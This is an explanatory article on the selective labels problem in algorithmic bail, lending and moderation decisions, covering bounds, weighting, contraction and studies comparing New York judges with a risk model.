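# Selective labels: when deferral and automation decisions hide the outcomes needed to evaluate and retrain models

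## How a decision hides the outcomes needed to judge it

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, court records eventually show whether the defendant returned. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, the records can't show whether the defendant would have returned if released. Similarly, a bank learns over the following years whether an applicant repays a loan, but only if it makes the loan. Outcomes that are recorded only for cases that received one particular decision are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the difficulty they create for machine learning, using bail as its main example. Economists had studied related problems since the 1970s, and medical statisticians know the problem as verification bias.

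A court that wants to test whether a model would predict better than its judges, or to train a new model on past cases, has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges chose to release, and judges release people who look safe to them. The EU AI Act now requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that accuracy computed from recorded outcomes alone may misstate how a system performs on everyone else.

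### Notation

D = 1 denotes the revealing decision, such as release or approval, which puts the outcome on record, and D = 0 denotes the decision that leaves it hidden. The latent outcome Y\* is the outcome a case would have under the revealing decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Y\* = 1 means that the event the model predicts, such as a missed court date or a default, would occur. A detained defendant therefore still has a Y\*, but no one can observe it.

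X stands for all the recorded features the model can use, such as age, charge and earlier missed court dates. U stands for private information that the human decision-maker has but that isn't in the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a doctor who has looked at an electrocardiogram that never reaches the model and a social worker who has heard something on the telephone.

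A deferral policy is a rule for which cases a model decides alone and which go to a person. For example, a court might release everyone whose predicted risk is below 30% and send the rest to a judge. The policy helps determine D, so it also affects which outcomes the court will have on record next year.

Two assumptions carry most of the statistical repair work. Outcomes are missing at random if, among cases with the same X, whether the outcome reached the record is unrelated to Y\*:

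$$P(Y^*=1 \mid X=x, D=1) = P(Y^*=1 \mid X=x, D=0).$$

Overlap holds if every kind of case has some chance of receiving the decision that reveals its outcome, that is, if $P(D=1 \mid X=x) > 0$ for every x that occurs.

### Letting through, inspecting, reviewing

In bail, lending and hiring, the institution observes an outcome because someone released the defendant, made the loan or hired the applicant. It then waits to see whether an event such as a loan default occurs.

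In other fields, the fact already exists, but someone must decide to inspect the case to reveal it. A taxpayer has reported honestly or not before an audit, and a patient's artery is blocked or not before a test. Inspections usually reveal outcomes for the cases that look worst, whereas releases reveal them for the cases that look best.

A decision can hide outcomes in a third way, when labels come only from human reviewers. A platform's model clears most posts and passes some to moderators, whose verdict becomes the label. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes an algorithm that makes a prediction for every arriving case but gets the true label only for cases it sends to a reviewer. Reviewers also have queues, so some missing labels are only late. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which is about language models that hand queries to experts, a label arrives only after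 an expert has worked through the queue to that query.

One institution can use several routes at once. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an online-payments example in which a model handles most purchases and fraud analysts review the hardest ones, perhaps 5% of the total. When an analyst reviews a purchase, their opinion goes on file. The institution can find out whether the purchase was actually fraudulent only if neither the model nor an analyst declined it.

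The missing-label problem differs from one that often accompanies it, in which the decision changes the outcome itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two parables. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug does, but can observe each patient's outcome only with the drug or without it. Filling in missing labels helps forecast Y\* under release, but it does not tell a child-protection agency how much a home visit reduces harm. Guerdan and colleagues cite a finding that models which ignore past interventions underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help. Decisions can also change the pool of people being assessed, as when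 loan applicants adjust their paperwork to suit a known scoring rule. Bail can also involve more than two options, because some courts release defendants under supervision, and Y\* under supervised release may differ from Y\* under plain release. The example below assumes one kind of release.

### Four hundred defendants

In a hypothetical example, 400 defendants have the same high recorded score, so X is identical for all of them. At their hearings, half show a warning sign, U, that no clerk records, such as an evasive answer about where they will be living. If released, 20% of the defendants without the sign and 60% of those with it would fail to appear. The judge releases all 200 defendants without the sign and 40 of the 200 with it, and those 40 are typical of their group.

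| | No warning sign | Warning sign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Would fail to appear if released | 40 | 120 | 160 (40%) |
| Judge releases | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Failures on record | 40 | 24 | 64 (26.7% of releases) |

An analyst who has X and the outcomes, but not the sign, finds 64 failures in 240 releases and concludes that defendants with this score fail to appear 26.7% of the time. The true figure is 40%. The estimate is too low because the judge was good at choosing lower-risk defendants to release, not because of the sample size or the arithmetic.

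Now the court adopts a rule that automatically releases anyone whose predicted risk is below 30%. A model trained on the record predicts a risk below 30% for all 400 defendants, so all of them are released. The court expects about 107 failures and gets 160. The extra 53 come from defendants the judge would have detained for a reason the model cannot access. The missing-at-random assumption fails here because the failure rate is 26.7% among those the judge released and 60% among the 160 the judge detained.

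### What the record supports without assumptions

Suppose the analyst refuses to assume anything about the detained. The overall rate splits into a recorded part and a hidden part:

$$P(Y^*=1) = P(Y^*=1 \mid D=1)\,P(D=1) + P(Y^*=1 \mid D=0)\,P(D=0).$$

The files supply every term except $P(Y^*=1 \mid D=0)$, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid D=1)\,P(D=1) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1) \;\le\; P(Y^*=1 \mid D=1)\,P(D=1) + P(D=0).$$

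For the 400 defendants, the lower end of the range is 64/400, or 16%, which assumes that all 160 detained defendants would have come to court. The upper end is (64 + 160)/400, or 56%, which assumes that none of them would have. The true rate of 40% and the 30% threshold both fall within this range, so we cannot tell from the record alone whether this group qualifies for automatic release.

Statisticians call such a range bounds. In this approach, known as partial identification, the analyst reports every value compatible with the data. Molinari's survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces this version to Charles Manski's 1989 work, which used the example of a follow-up of homeless people, some of whom the interviewers could not find six months later. The width of the range equals the share of hidden cases, here 40 percentage points. More data of the same kind would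 not narrow it, so even four million defendants under the same judge would give a range of 16% to 56%.

A common complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried them on survey data in 1953 and gave them up for this reason. A compromise is to limit how much the hidden cases may differ from the recorded ones. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this with a number Γ. At the same X, the odds of the event among hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among recorded ones. Setting Γ = 1 is the same as assuming the outcomes are missing at random. Setting Γ = 2 narrows the range for the 400 defendants to roughly 22% to 33%, but this excludes the true rate, because the real odds ratio in the example is a little over 4 (odds of 1.5 among the detained against 0.36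 among the released). An analyst couldn't tell from the court's files to choose 4 over 2, and would need knowledge of the field or extra outcomes to set Γ.

A hospital may be able to recover some hidden outcomes by linking its files with those of other hospitals and learning what happened to patients who went elsewhere. It helps to choose the outcomes that would reduce uncertainty the most. In Mansouri's experiments on loans with known repayments, recovering about 16% of the deliberately hidden labels, chosen in this way, cut the uncertainty about the model's worst losses by a median of 61%, compared with 16% when labels were chosen at random. A bail court can't recover outcomes from other records, because a detained defendant was never released and no record could show what they would have done.

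### Weighting, and where it breaks

The standard correction, inverse probability weighting, counts each recorded case by one over its chance of being recorded. Let $\pi(x) = P(D=1 \mid X=x)$ be the release rate for cases with features x. For n cases the estimate is

$$\hat P(Y^*=1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D_i\,Y_i^*}{\pi(X_i)}.$$

Hidden cases have D = 0, so they drop out of the sum. A recorded case that had a 0.05 probability of being recorded counts as 20, because it represents itself and 19 similar cases that stayed hidden. The factor D/π(X) can weight a model's errors as well as the outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses it this way to estimate how a model will perform at a new site, adding a second weight for the difference in population.

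Suppose the clerk had written down the warning sign. Defendants without it had a release probability of 1, so each one released counts once. Defendants with it had a probability of 0.2, so each one released counts five times. The estimated number of failures is 40 × 1 + 24 × 5 = 160, which is the true number. Without the sign in the files, every defendant appears to have had the same release probability, 240/400 or 0.6, so each released defendant counts 1.67 times and the 64 failures become 107, the same as the naive estimate. Weighting can correct for a judge's selection on X but not on U.

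Now suppose the clerk records the sign but the judge releases none of the 200 who show it. Missing at random still holds, but the method fails because the second group has no released defendants to weight. The formula gives 40/400, or 10%, as though all 200 would have come to court. Small release probabilities cause a milder version of this problem. If one released defendant stands for 20, whether that person comes to court changes the estimate by 20 failures.

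An analyst can partly check overlap by looking for kinds of case with no releases. But Ulichney and Coston list missing at random among the assumptions that the data cannot directly test, and Molinari calls it non-refutable, meaning that no pattern in the observed records could contradict it. Liu, Raji and colleagues give an everyday example of how it fails, a judge who takes the defendant's demeanour into account. Recording more of what the judge sees makes missing at random more plausible but can make overlap less plausible, because it sorts cases into finer kinds, some of which an experienced judge may treat the same way every time. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when there is no private information.

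Other methods look for help outside X. Contraction, for instance, exploits the fact that some judges release more people than others.

### Which errors correct themselves

A model's decisions affect the data its owners later use to evaluate or retrain it. This feedback loop can correct the model's mistakes or preserve them, depending on how outcomes get recorded.

When letting a case through reveals its outcome, wrongly trusting a group produces evidence of the mistake. The court that automatically released all 400 defendants now has 400 outcomes, 160 of them failures. Its next estimate of the failure rate is 40%, which is above the threshold, so the automatic releases stop. This correction came after 53 more failures than planned, and it required someone to re-estimate the rate.

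If the group goes back to the judge, the judge will again release the 200 without the sign and 40 of the others, and the failure rate among new releases will drop back to 26.7%. A court that retrains only on its latest year of data will then conclude that the score is safe again and resume automatic releases.

Wrongly refusing a group produces no evidence of the mistake. Suppose the court, having learned of the 40% failure rate, detains everyone with this score. Its records will never show that 200 of them had a 20% risk, well below its threshold for detention. If the court later began sending text-message reminders and the whole group's failure rate fell to 25%, it wouldn't notice that either.

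*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that retraining on selective labels can lead to the worst available model. Everyone in the example has a good outcome, which can be read as repaying a loan. Nine-tenths of applicants have the feature value −1 and one-tenth have +1. The lender's score is θ times the feature, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. Any θ above zero therefore rejects nine-tenths of applicants, although all of them would repay. Retraining on the accepted tenth, all of whom repaid, favours an ever higher score for the value +1, so θ goes to B, the worst value available. With everyone's outcomes, the lender would have chosen θ = 0 and accepted all of them. The applicants never change their behaviour in this example, so the harm comes entirely from the missing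 labels. The model is contrived, since with one parameter the lender cannot raise one group's score without lowering the other's. A more flexible model need not get worse at each round, but it would still have no data with which to improve.

A lender should worry about unseen mistakes among the people it refuses, but a platform that learns outcomes through review should worry about those among the posts it lets pass. If the platform's model wrongly suspects a harmless post, a moderator clears it and the correction goes into the training data. If the model wrongly clears a harmful post, no moderator sees it, and the error stays hidden unless a user complains. Tax audits have the same problem. Auditing an honest taxpayer creates a record that they were honest, while an evader who is never audited looks the same in the files as every other unaudited taxpayer.

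The direct remedy is exploration, which means deliberately giving some cases the revealing decision, often at random, to learn their outcomes. This restores overlap because every kind of case then has a known, nonzero chance of receiving that decision. On a platform, exploration takes some of the moderators' time. In bail and lending, it leads to some extra missed court dates or defaults, so courts and lenders explore less than would be statistically ideal.

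### Two error rates for the same case

A deferral policy should send each case to whichever is less likely to get it wrong, the model or the person. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) scores each case by the expected human error minus the expected model error, and gives the cases with the highest scores to the model. Average accuracy is not enough to compute this score. On retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, doctors erred on about 5.5% of cases and the algorithm on about 4%. The best division of cases between them lowered the error to about 3.5%, which is better than giving every case to the algorithm. Raghu and colleagues could work this out because several doctors had graded each photograph in their evaluation set, and grading a photograph does not hide the outcomes needed for the comparison.

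Bail records alone cannot establish whether a judge makes fewer errors than an automatic rule that releases everyone. In the example of the 400 defendants, we can count releasing someone who then fails to appear and detaining someone who would have come to court as equal errors. The judge released all 240 defendants whose outcomes were recorded, as the rule would have, so both make the same 64 errors on those cases. They differ only on the 160 detained defendants, whose outcomes are hidden. The judge is wrong about 64 of them and the rule about 96, which brings the totals to 128 errors for the judge and 160 for the rule. But the same records are compatible with 224 errors for the judge and 64 for the rule, if every detained defendant would have come to court, or with the reverse, if none would have. Mansouri gives a starker example, in which outcomes exist for a quarter of the population,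 half of them zeros and half ones. A model that always predicts zero and a model that always predicts one then have the same recorded accuracy, though either could be far better than the other across the whole population.

Once a deferral policy is running, more data is missing. If the model releases a defendant by itself, the court learns the outcome but not what a judge would have decided. If the model defers to a judge who detains the defendant, the court has the judge's decision but no outcome. Both are available only for cases that the model deferred and the judge then released, a group selected first by the model and then by the judge.

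This matters for learning to defer, which trains the model and the deferral policy together. Leitão and colleagues observe that it needs both a human prediction and the true outcome for every training case. A payments company whose analysts see only the hardest 5% of purchases has no human predictions for the other 95%, and guessing them from the 5% is unsafe because those purchases were selected for being harder. The company therefore cannot build or update such a policy from its own operating data. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) contrasts standard training data, which include the true label and the correctness of every expert, with live use, where the system receives feedback only on the action it took.

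When reviewers supply the labels, their own errors are hidden too. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* assumes, like much of the work it builds on, that human labels are perfect. Under that assumption, a moderator's error rate is zero by definition, so a comparison can never show the model to be more accurate. Measuring the moderator's error rate requires a second opinion on the same post from someone who has not seen the first. This reduces the number of cases a team can review. Leitão and colleagues estimate that if each of n analysts reviews every deferred case, the team gets through one nth as many.

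## New York City bail: comparing an algorithm with judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with New York City's bail judges, using the fact that some judges release far more people than others. One judge's records cannot show whether a model would make fewer errors than that judge. But if the court assigns cases to judges at random, the lenient judges' records include outcomes for the kind of defendant a stricter judge would have jailed.

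### The defendants and the model

In the working paper that preceded the article, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) began with 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. They dropped cases in which the police had sent the person home with a ticket giving a court date, and cases that ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases in which a judge made a pretrial release decision. Judges released 73.6% of these defendants. Of those released, 15.2% failed to appear in court and 25.8% were rearrested before their case ended. The team set aside 203,338 cases until the final draft so that they could not tune the model, even by accident, to the data used to evaluate it.

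The model uses the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but no other demographic information. Judges also see the defendant in person and receive a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which includes whether the defendant has a local address and expects someone to come to court in support. The study therefore compares the model with judges who already have a simple risk tool.

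The model is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It predicts failure to appear, because New York is one of a handful of states that ask judges to consider only flight risk, not public safety. The article often calls this outcome "crime", but its main New York results are about missed court dates. A logistic regression also improved on the judges, but the gain from the trees was about 25% larger.

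The model's predictions cast doubt on some releases. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% were rearrested. These releases can be evaluated despite selective labels, because the outcomes are on record and a defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues call the missing-data problem one-sided, since the only unknown is what jailed defendants would have done if released.

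A judge could still defend those releases by arguing that jail is so harmful that even a 56% chance of a missed hearing doesn't justify it. But a judge with that view should jail only defendants who are riskier still, and New York's judges jailed about a quarter of all defendants. The model predicts a risk below 56% for most of the people they jailed, but the judges may have had information that the model lacked, and nobody observed what these defendants would have done if released. To find out whether judges rank defendants badly or just require a very high risk before jailing anyone, the team needed a comparison that does not depend on the jailed defendants' outcomes.

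### Contraction step by step

Contraction is such a comparison. Suppose, in an invented example, that a group of lenient judges and a group of strict judges each hear 1,000 cases, and that chance alone decides which group hears which case. The lenient judges release 900 people, of whom 170 fail to appear. The strict judges release 700, of whom 110 fail to appear. An analyst takes the lenient judges' 900 releases and sorts them by the model's predicted risk:

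| Predicted risk | Released by lenient judges | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 50 |
| High | 100 | 40 |
| Medium | 300 | 60 |
| Low | 400 | 20 |
| Total | 900 | 170 |

Next the analyst detains people on paper, starting from the top of the ranking, until 700 remain free, the same number the strict judges released. This removes the first two rows and their 90 failures, leaving 80. The strict judges jailed just as many people but had 110 failures.

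The analyst can also stop at the point where failures, rather than releases, match those of the strict judges. Reducing failures from 170 to 110 means preventing 60. Detaining the top 100 people prevents 50, and detaining 25 more from the next row prevents another 10, if failures are spread evenly within the row. Using the model therefore takes 125 extra detentions to achieve the same reduction that the strict judges achieved with 200.

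In symbols, let N be the lenient judges' caseload and r the release rate to match. Let S(r) be the rN defendants with the lowest predicted risk among those the lenient judges released. The estimated failure rate, counted per case heard, is

$$\hat F(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S(r)} Y_i^*.$$

S(r) contains only people whom a lenient judge released, so every Y\* in the sum is on record and the procedure doesn't require guessing any hidden outcomes. The 100 people whom the lenient judges jailed stay in jail and contribute no failures.

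Contraction can fairly test a ranking even if it comes from a badly trained model. In New York, the training data consist only of released defendants, so selective labels may bias the model's predictions. But contraction scores the ranking on what defendants did, not on what the model predicted they would do, and a poor ranking would prevent fewer failures.

### What New York's stricter judges did

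To find judges with comparable caseloads, Kleinberg and colleagues divided the New York cases into 1,628 cells, each covering one borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within a cell, cases are assigned to judges almost at random. The researchers kept the 577 cells with at least five judges, which together contain 56.5% of the cases, and sorted the judges in each cell into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released about 83% of defendants.

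The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed somewhat more people than the most lenient fifth. If they had chosen the extra people by predicted risk, all of them could have come from the riskiest tail. Only 33.2% did, and the rest came from across the risk range. Stricter judges therefore do not simply jail the next riskiest defendants in the model's ranking.

Departing from that list led to worse results. The table compares each group of judges with the most lenient fifth. The last two columns, calculated by contraction, show what the same judges could have achieved by choosing their extra detentions by predicted risk.

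| Judges, by leniency | Extra detentions (percentage points) | Fall in failures to appear | Extra detentions needed for the same fall | Fall in failures with the same extra detentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 2.8 | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 4.2 | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 6.8 | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 11.2 | 49.8% |
| Average | 13.0 | 18.7% | 6.3 | 32.9% |

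On average, stricter judges raised the detention rate by 13.0 percentage points, but could have achieved the same reduction in failures by raising it 6.3 points. This is the study's most secure result because it uses only outcomes that courts recorded, though it relies on some assumptions about the judges.

### Are the judges comparable?

The first assumption is that lenient and strict judges hear the same mix of cases. If lenient judges got safer defendants, their failure counts would be low for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The division into cells is the main protection, because judges in the same courthouse on the same weekday in the same month draw on the same stream of arrests. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked that defendants' risk, as estimated from recorded features, varied with the judge's leniency no more than chance would explain. This check cannot cover information that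 only the judge sees, but a rota seems unlikely to sort defendants by demeanour while leaving their criminal records balanced.

Chance can still bias the comparison in a small cell. A judge who hears few cases there may look lenient only because those defendants happened to be low-risk. The lenient group would then include an unusually safe caseload, which would make the algorithm look slightly better than it is. Larger cells reduce this risk.

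The second assumption is that the lenient judges are no better than other judges at choosing whom to jail. In contraction, the lenient judges have already jailed some people before the algorithm chooses more, so the algorithm's result benefits from any skill those judges had. In the invented example, suppose the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting defendants who were about to leave town, and their 100 detentions consisted of exactly those people. The 80 failures would then reflect the judges' skill as well as the model's, and a court that used the model alone or with ordinary judges would do worse.

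Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of such private insight by comparing judges at the same level of predicted risk. They estimated outcomes for the defendants whom stricter judges jailed, using similar defendants whom the same judges had released, and compared the result with the most lenient judges' records. If the stricter judges had used a lot of useful private information when jailing these extra people, the estimated failure rates would have been too low, as they were for the 400 defendants with the unrecorded warning sign. The rates were close, especially among low-risk defendants. A large difference in skill is therefore less likely but still possible, because an unusually perceptive lenient judge and an unusually perceptive strict judge could produce offsetting errors.

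The test also provides no evidence about the people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, roughly 17% of the caseload. Contraction likewise can evaluate an algorithm only at release rates up to about 83%, the rate of the most lenient judges. Evaluating an algorithm that releases more people requires extrapolating from the trend across judges or making an assumption about the people in jail.

### Simulating a rule for the whole city

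A city considering such a tool would want to know what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, including releasing people whom all the judges would have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this with a policy simulation that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases everyone below a cut-off. The simulation uses the recorded outcome if a judge had also released the person, and otherwise imputes the outcome from released defendants with similar recorded features. The imputation assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which contraction does not require.

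The simulated rule reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264 and released 736, about 112 of whom failed to appear. The rule would reduce those failures to about 84 if it jailed as many people as the judges did, or jail about 153 people if it kept failures at the judges' level.

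Those 153 detentions imply a release rate of almost 85%, which is higher than that of the most lenient fifth of judges, so the data offer no direct test of the 41.9% figure. The 24.7% figure uses a release rate within the observed range, so it can be roughly compared with a contraction estimate. The middle fifth of judges by leniency released people at about the city's average rate, and ranking defendants by risk would have reduced their failures by about 15%. The simulated reduction is larger, at least partly because the simulation can also release low-risk people whom lenient judges jailed and jail riskier people in their place. That part of the gain depends on outcomes that nobody observed.

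Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much private information the judges would need for the algorithm's gain to disappear. They assumed that every jailed defendant's true risk was α times the model's prediction, up to a maximum of 100%. With α = 1, the simulation gives the main result, a 41.9% cut in the number of people jailed. If the jailed defendants were three times as risky as predicted, the rule could still jail 18.5% fewer people with no rise in failures to appear, and even at α = 25 it could jail 6.0% fewer. The gain disappears only in the limit where everyone in jail would have failed to appear, because a court could not then safely release any of them.

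In the example of the 400 defendants, the judge had a great deal of private information, and α was 2.25 (60% among those jailed against 26.7% among those released). The direction of the New York result is therefore robust, but a threefold error in predicted risk removes more than half of the benefit. Using a single multiple for everyone is also a simplification. Private information probably matters most for defendants with short records and minor charges, whom the algorithm would release, because a judge who jails such a person presumably had a reason. If the model predicts a 5% risk for someone and the judge correctly saw a 50% risk, the multiple for that person is ten.

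This problem can be even harder in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a case study of predicting neurological recovery, finds the assumptions behind weighting and imputation difficult to justify when the decision that hides the outcome depends on the same judgement that the model is supposed to support. Bail decisions also depend on that kind of judgement, but New York's judges disagree with one another, which makes the problem easier to address there.

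Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation on a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants. The algorithm could reduce crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jail 24.5% fewer people at the same crime rate. These gains are smaller than in New York. The national records do not identify the judge, so contraction is impossible and the whole result depends on imputation.

### What if judges want something else?

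A judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different goal. For example, a judge might jail a man with a low risk of flight because he seems likely to attack his partner. That decision would count as a mistake if it were scored on missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, where a payoff is anything the decision-maker values. It can affect contraction as much as the simulation, because even complete data on failures to appear would not include the other harms the judge was trying to prevent.

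The team first replies that they chose bail because the law narrows the judge's goals. A New York judge is supposed to consider only flight risk. They contrast this with sentencing, where a judge also weighs deterrence, retribution and remorse, none of which is in the data. An algorithm that predicted reoffending better than a judge would not necessarily be better at sentencing.

The second reply allows for the possibility that judges don't follow the law so closely. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities. An unstated concern with violence would therefore not explain the judges' choices, unless they were pursuing it badly. Judges may still have been pursuing goals that courts don't record, such as keeping a parent at home with children. The simulation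 also assumes that the algorithm's decision is final, whereas a real court would probably let judges override it.

A New York judge can release a defendant outright, refuse release, or set a sum that the defendant must post to go free. Setting bail requires predicting both whether the defendant will return to court and how much the defendant can pay. Kleinberg and colleagues reduce the decision to whether the defendant went free, so a judge who sets bail at $1,000 expecting the defendant to pay is counted as having chosen jail if the defendant can't. Some apparent mistakes about flight risk could therefore be mistakes about what defendants could pay.

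The reply is that the simplification also limits the algorithm, which must choose between release and jail and cannot use bail to encourage people to return. The team report that other ways of handling money bail make little difference to the results. Another advantage of contraction is that the people it leaves at liberty were released on terms a judge set, so their recorded outcomes already include the effect of any bond. When the simulation releases someone who could not pay, it estimates the outcome from similar people, some of whom had money at stake.

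### Predicting the judge

The study's last comparison is about why judges depart from a risk ranking. The team trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the same recorded features, without using data on who failed to appear. Its output, the "predicted judge", is the decision New York judges typically make for a defendant with a given charge and record.

In New York, releasing defendants by the predicted judge's ranking gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Real judges differ from the predicted judge, a model that imitates their habits, whenever something outside the record affects their decisions. If that information were usually useful, as the warning sign was for the 400 defendants, real judges should have done better than the model. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a key problem is judges responding to "noise" as if it were signal. Such noise could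 include a defendant's manner or clothes on the day of arrest, or the judge's mood.

This finding helps explain the results of the sensitivity tests. Judges can have private information and still make worse decisions overall by using it, if they give too much weight to details that predict little. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from contraction, because whenever the predicted judge releases someone whom the real judge jailed, the outcome is missing and the analyst has to impute it. The result is also an average over many judges, so a few may still have had instincts worth following.

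### Contraction outside New York

*The Selective Labels Problem*, which has the same authors as the New York study, first set out contraction as a general method and tested it on data from health care and insurance as well as criminal justice. Any institution can use contraction if it assigns cases to decision-makers more or less at random and the decision-makers differ in leniency. In its basic form, the method starts with the single most lenient decision-maker and requires a yes-or-no outcome.

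The method's accuracy depends heavily on the most lenient decision-maker. If that person approves 95% of cases, the analyst can test almost any policy, but if they approve 60%, the analyst can test only policies at least that strict. The number of cases also matters. If the most lenient judge has heard only 50, two unlucky releases change the failure rate by four percentage points, which could be larger than the difference under study. The New York study pools judges into fifths, which gives larger numbers but lowers the highest release rate that can be tested, because a group's average release rate is below that of its most lenient member.

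Contraction also requires the model to mostly agree with the lenient judges about whom to jail. In the invented court, lenient judges jailed 100 of 1,000 people. If the model rates 60 of those 100 as low risk, then on its own it would release them and jail 60 others to keep the release rate at 70%. Contraction cannot make that exchange, because the 60 have no recorded outcomes. It measures how well the model does when it can only add to the lenient judges' jailings, which may be better or worse than the model would do alone. If the model would also jail all 100, the two results are the same.

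*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier uses of multiple judges as largely heuristic and gives them a more formal basis. It treats the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a decision but is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. The two most important conditions are that judges differ in how they treat defendants with the same observed features X, and that assignment is independent of the hidden causes U, which random assignment ensures.

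Under random assignment, the share of defendants who would fail to appear if released is the same in every judge's caseload, so each judge's records can be used to calculate worst-case bounds on the same number. In the invented court, the bounds from the lenient judges' records are 17% (the 170 recorded failures) and 27% (if all 100 people in jail would also have failed). The bounds from the strict judges' records are 11% and 41%. The true rate must lie in both ranges, but the strict judges' range contains the lenient judges' range, so it doesn't narrow the bounds. Only a judge who released everyone would reduce the range to a single figure. With real judges, an exact answer requires some further assumption about how their decisions relate to U.

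An analyst can supply that assumption by building a statistical model of the judges. The model specifies how X and U might affect both the release decision and the outcome, and gives each judge a separate level of leniency. Each decision then provides evidence about U. If a very lenient judge jailed a defendant whose record looks harmless, the judge probably saw something alarming, so the defendant's estimated risk rises. It rises much less if a very strict judge jailed the same defendant. This approach uses every judge's cases and can estimate what would happen at release rates that no judge has tried. But the analyst has to assume a particular mathematical form for the influence of U, including that whatever makes judges more likely to jail people also makes those people more likely to fail. If New York's judges were often reacting to noise, that assumption would be wrong for many of their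 decisions.

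## New York City bail again: judges' errors and racial disparity

Kleinberg and colleagues' policy simulation had to impute what jailed defendants would have done if released. Economists who later studied the same New York courts avoided that step by making more use of the differences among judges. They also asked whether judges treat equally risky Black and white defendants alike, and whether unknown motives or private information could explain a judge's apparent mistakes.

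### Extending a line to full release

If a randomly assigned judge released everyone, that judge's records would show the average risk of all defendants. No judge in New York does this, so *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates the average by plotting each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, then extending the trend to a release rate of 100%. Misconduct (Y\* = 1) means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

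Suppose three invented judges hear comparable cases:

| Judge | Release rate | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct per 100 cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 14.0 |
| B | 80% | 23% | 18.4 |
| C | 90% | 26% | 23.4 |
| Line extended to full release | 100% | 29% | 29.0 |

The misconduct rate rises by three points for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so the line reaches 29% at full release. Judge C's records alone would give bounds of 23.4% to 33.4%, depending on what the ten detained defendants in every hundred would have done. Choosing 29% means assuming that 5.6 of those ten would have committed misconduct. This continues the pattern in the table, where Judge B's ten extra releases add 4.4 cases to Judge A's total and Judge C's next ten add 5.0.

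The pattern might not continue. In Arnold and colleagues' simple model, a straight line is exactly right if lenient and strict judges are, on average, equally good at ranking defendants by risk. If skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, the right shape is a curve. For example, if Judge C were unusually perceptive and detained only people who were certain to commit misconduct, the true average would be 33.4%, and the straight line would give the wrong figure. The method does not require judges to agree on who is riskiest.

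Arnold and colleagues fitted three types of curve to data from 268 judges and 595,186 cases. One of these, a local linear fit, gives the most weight to judges whose release rates are closest to 100%.

| Shape | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% |

They also tested the method on a quantity known for every defendant, misconduct predicted from recorded features. They hid the predictions for jailed defendants, extrapolated as before, and came close to the true average predictions for both groups. This suggests the extrapolation works for recorded features, but judges' private information could still make it inaccurate for actual misconduct.

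### From average risk to the release gap

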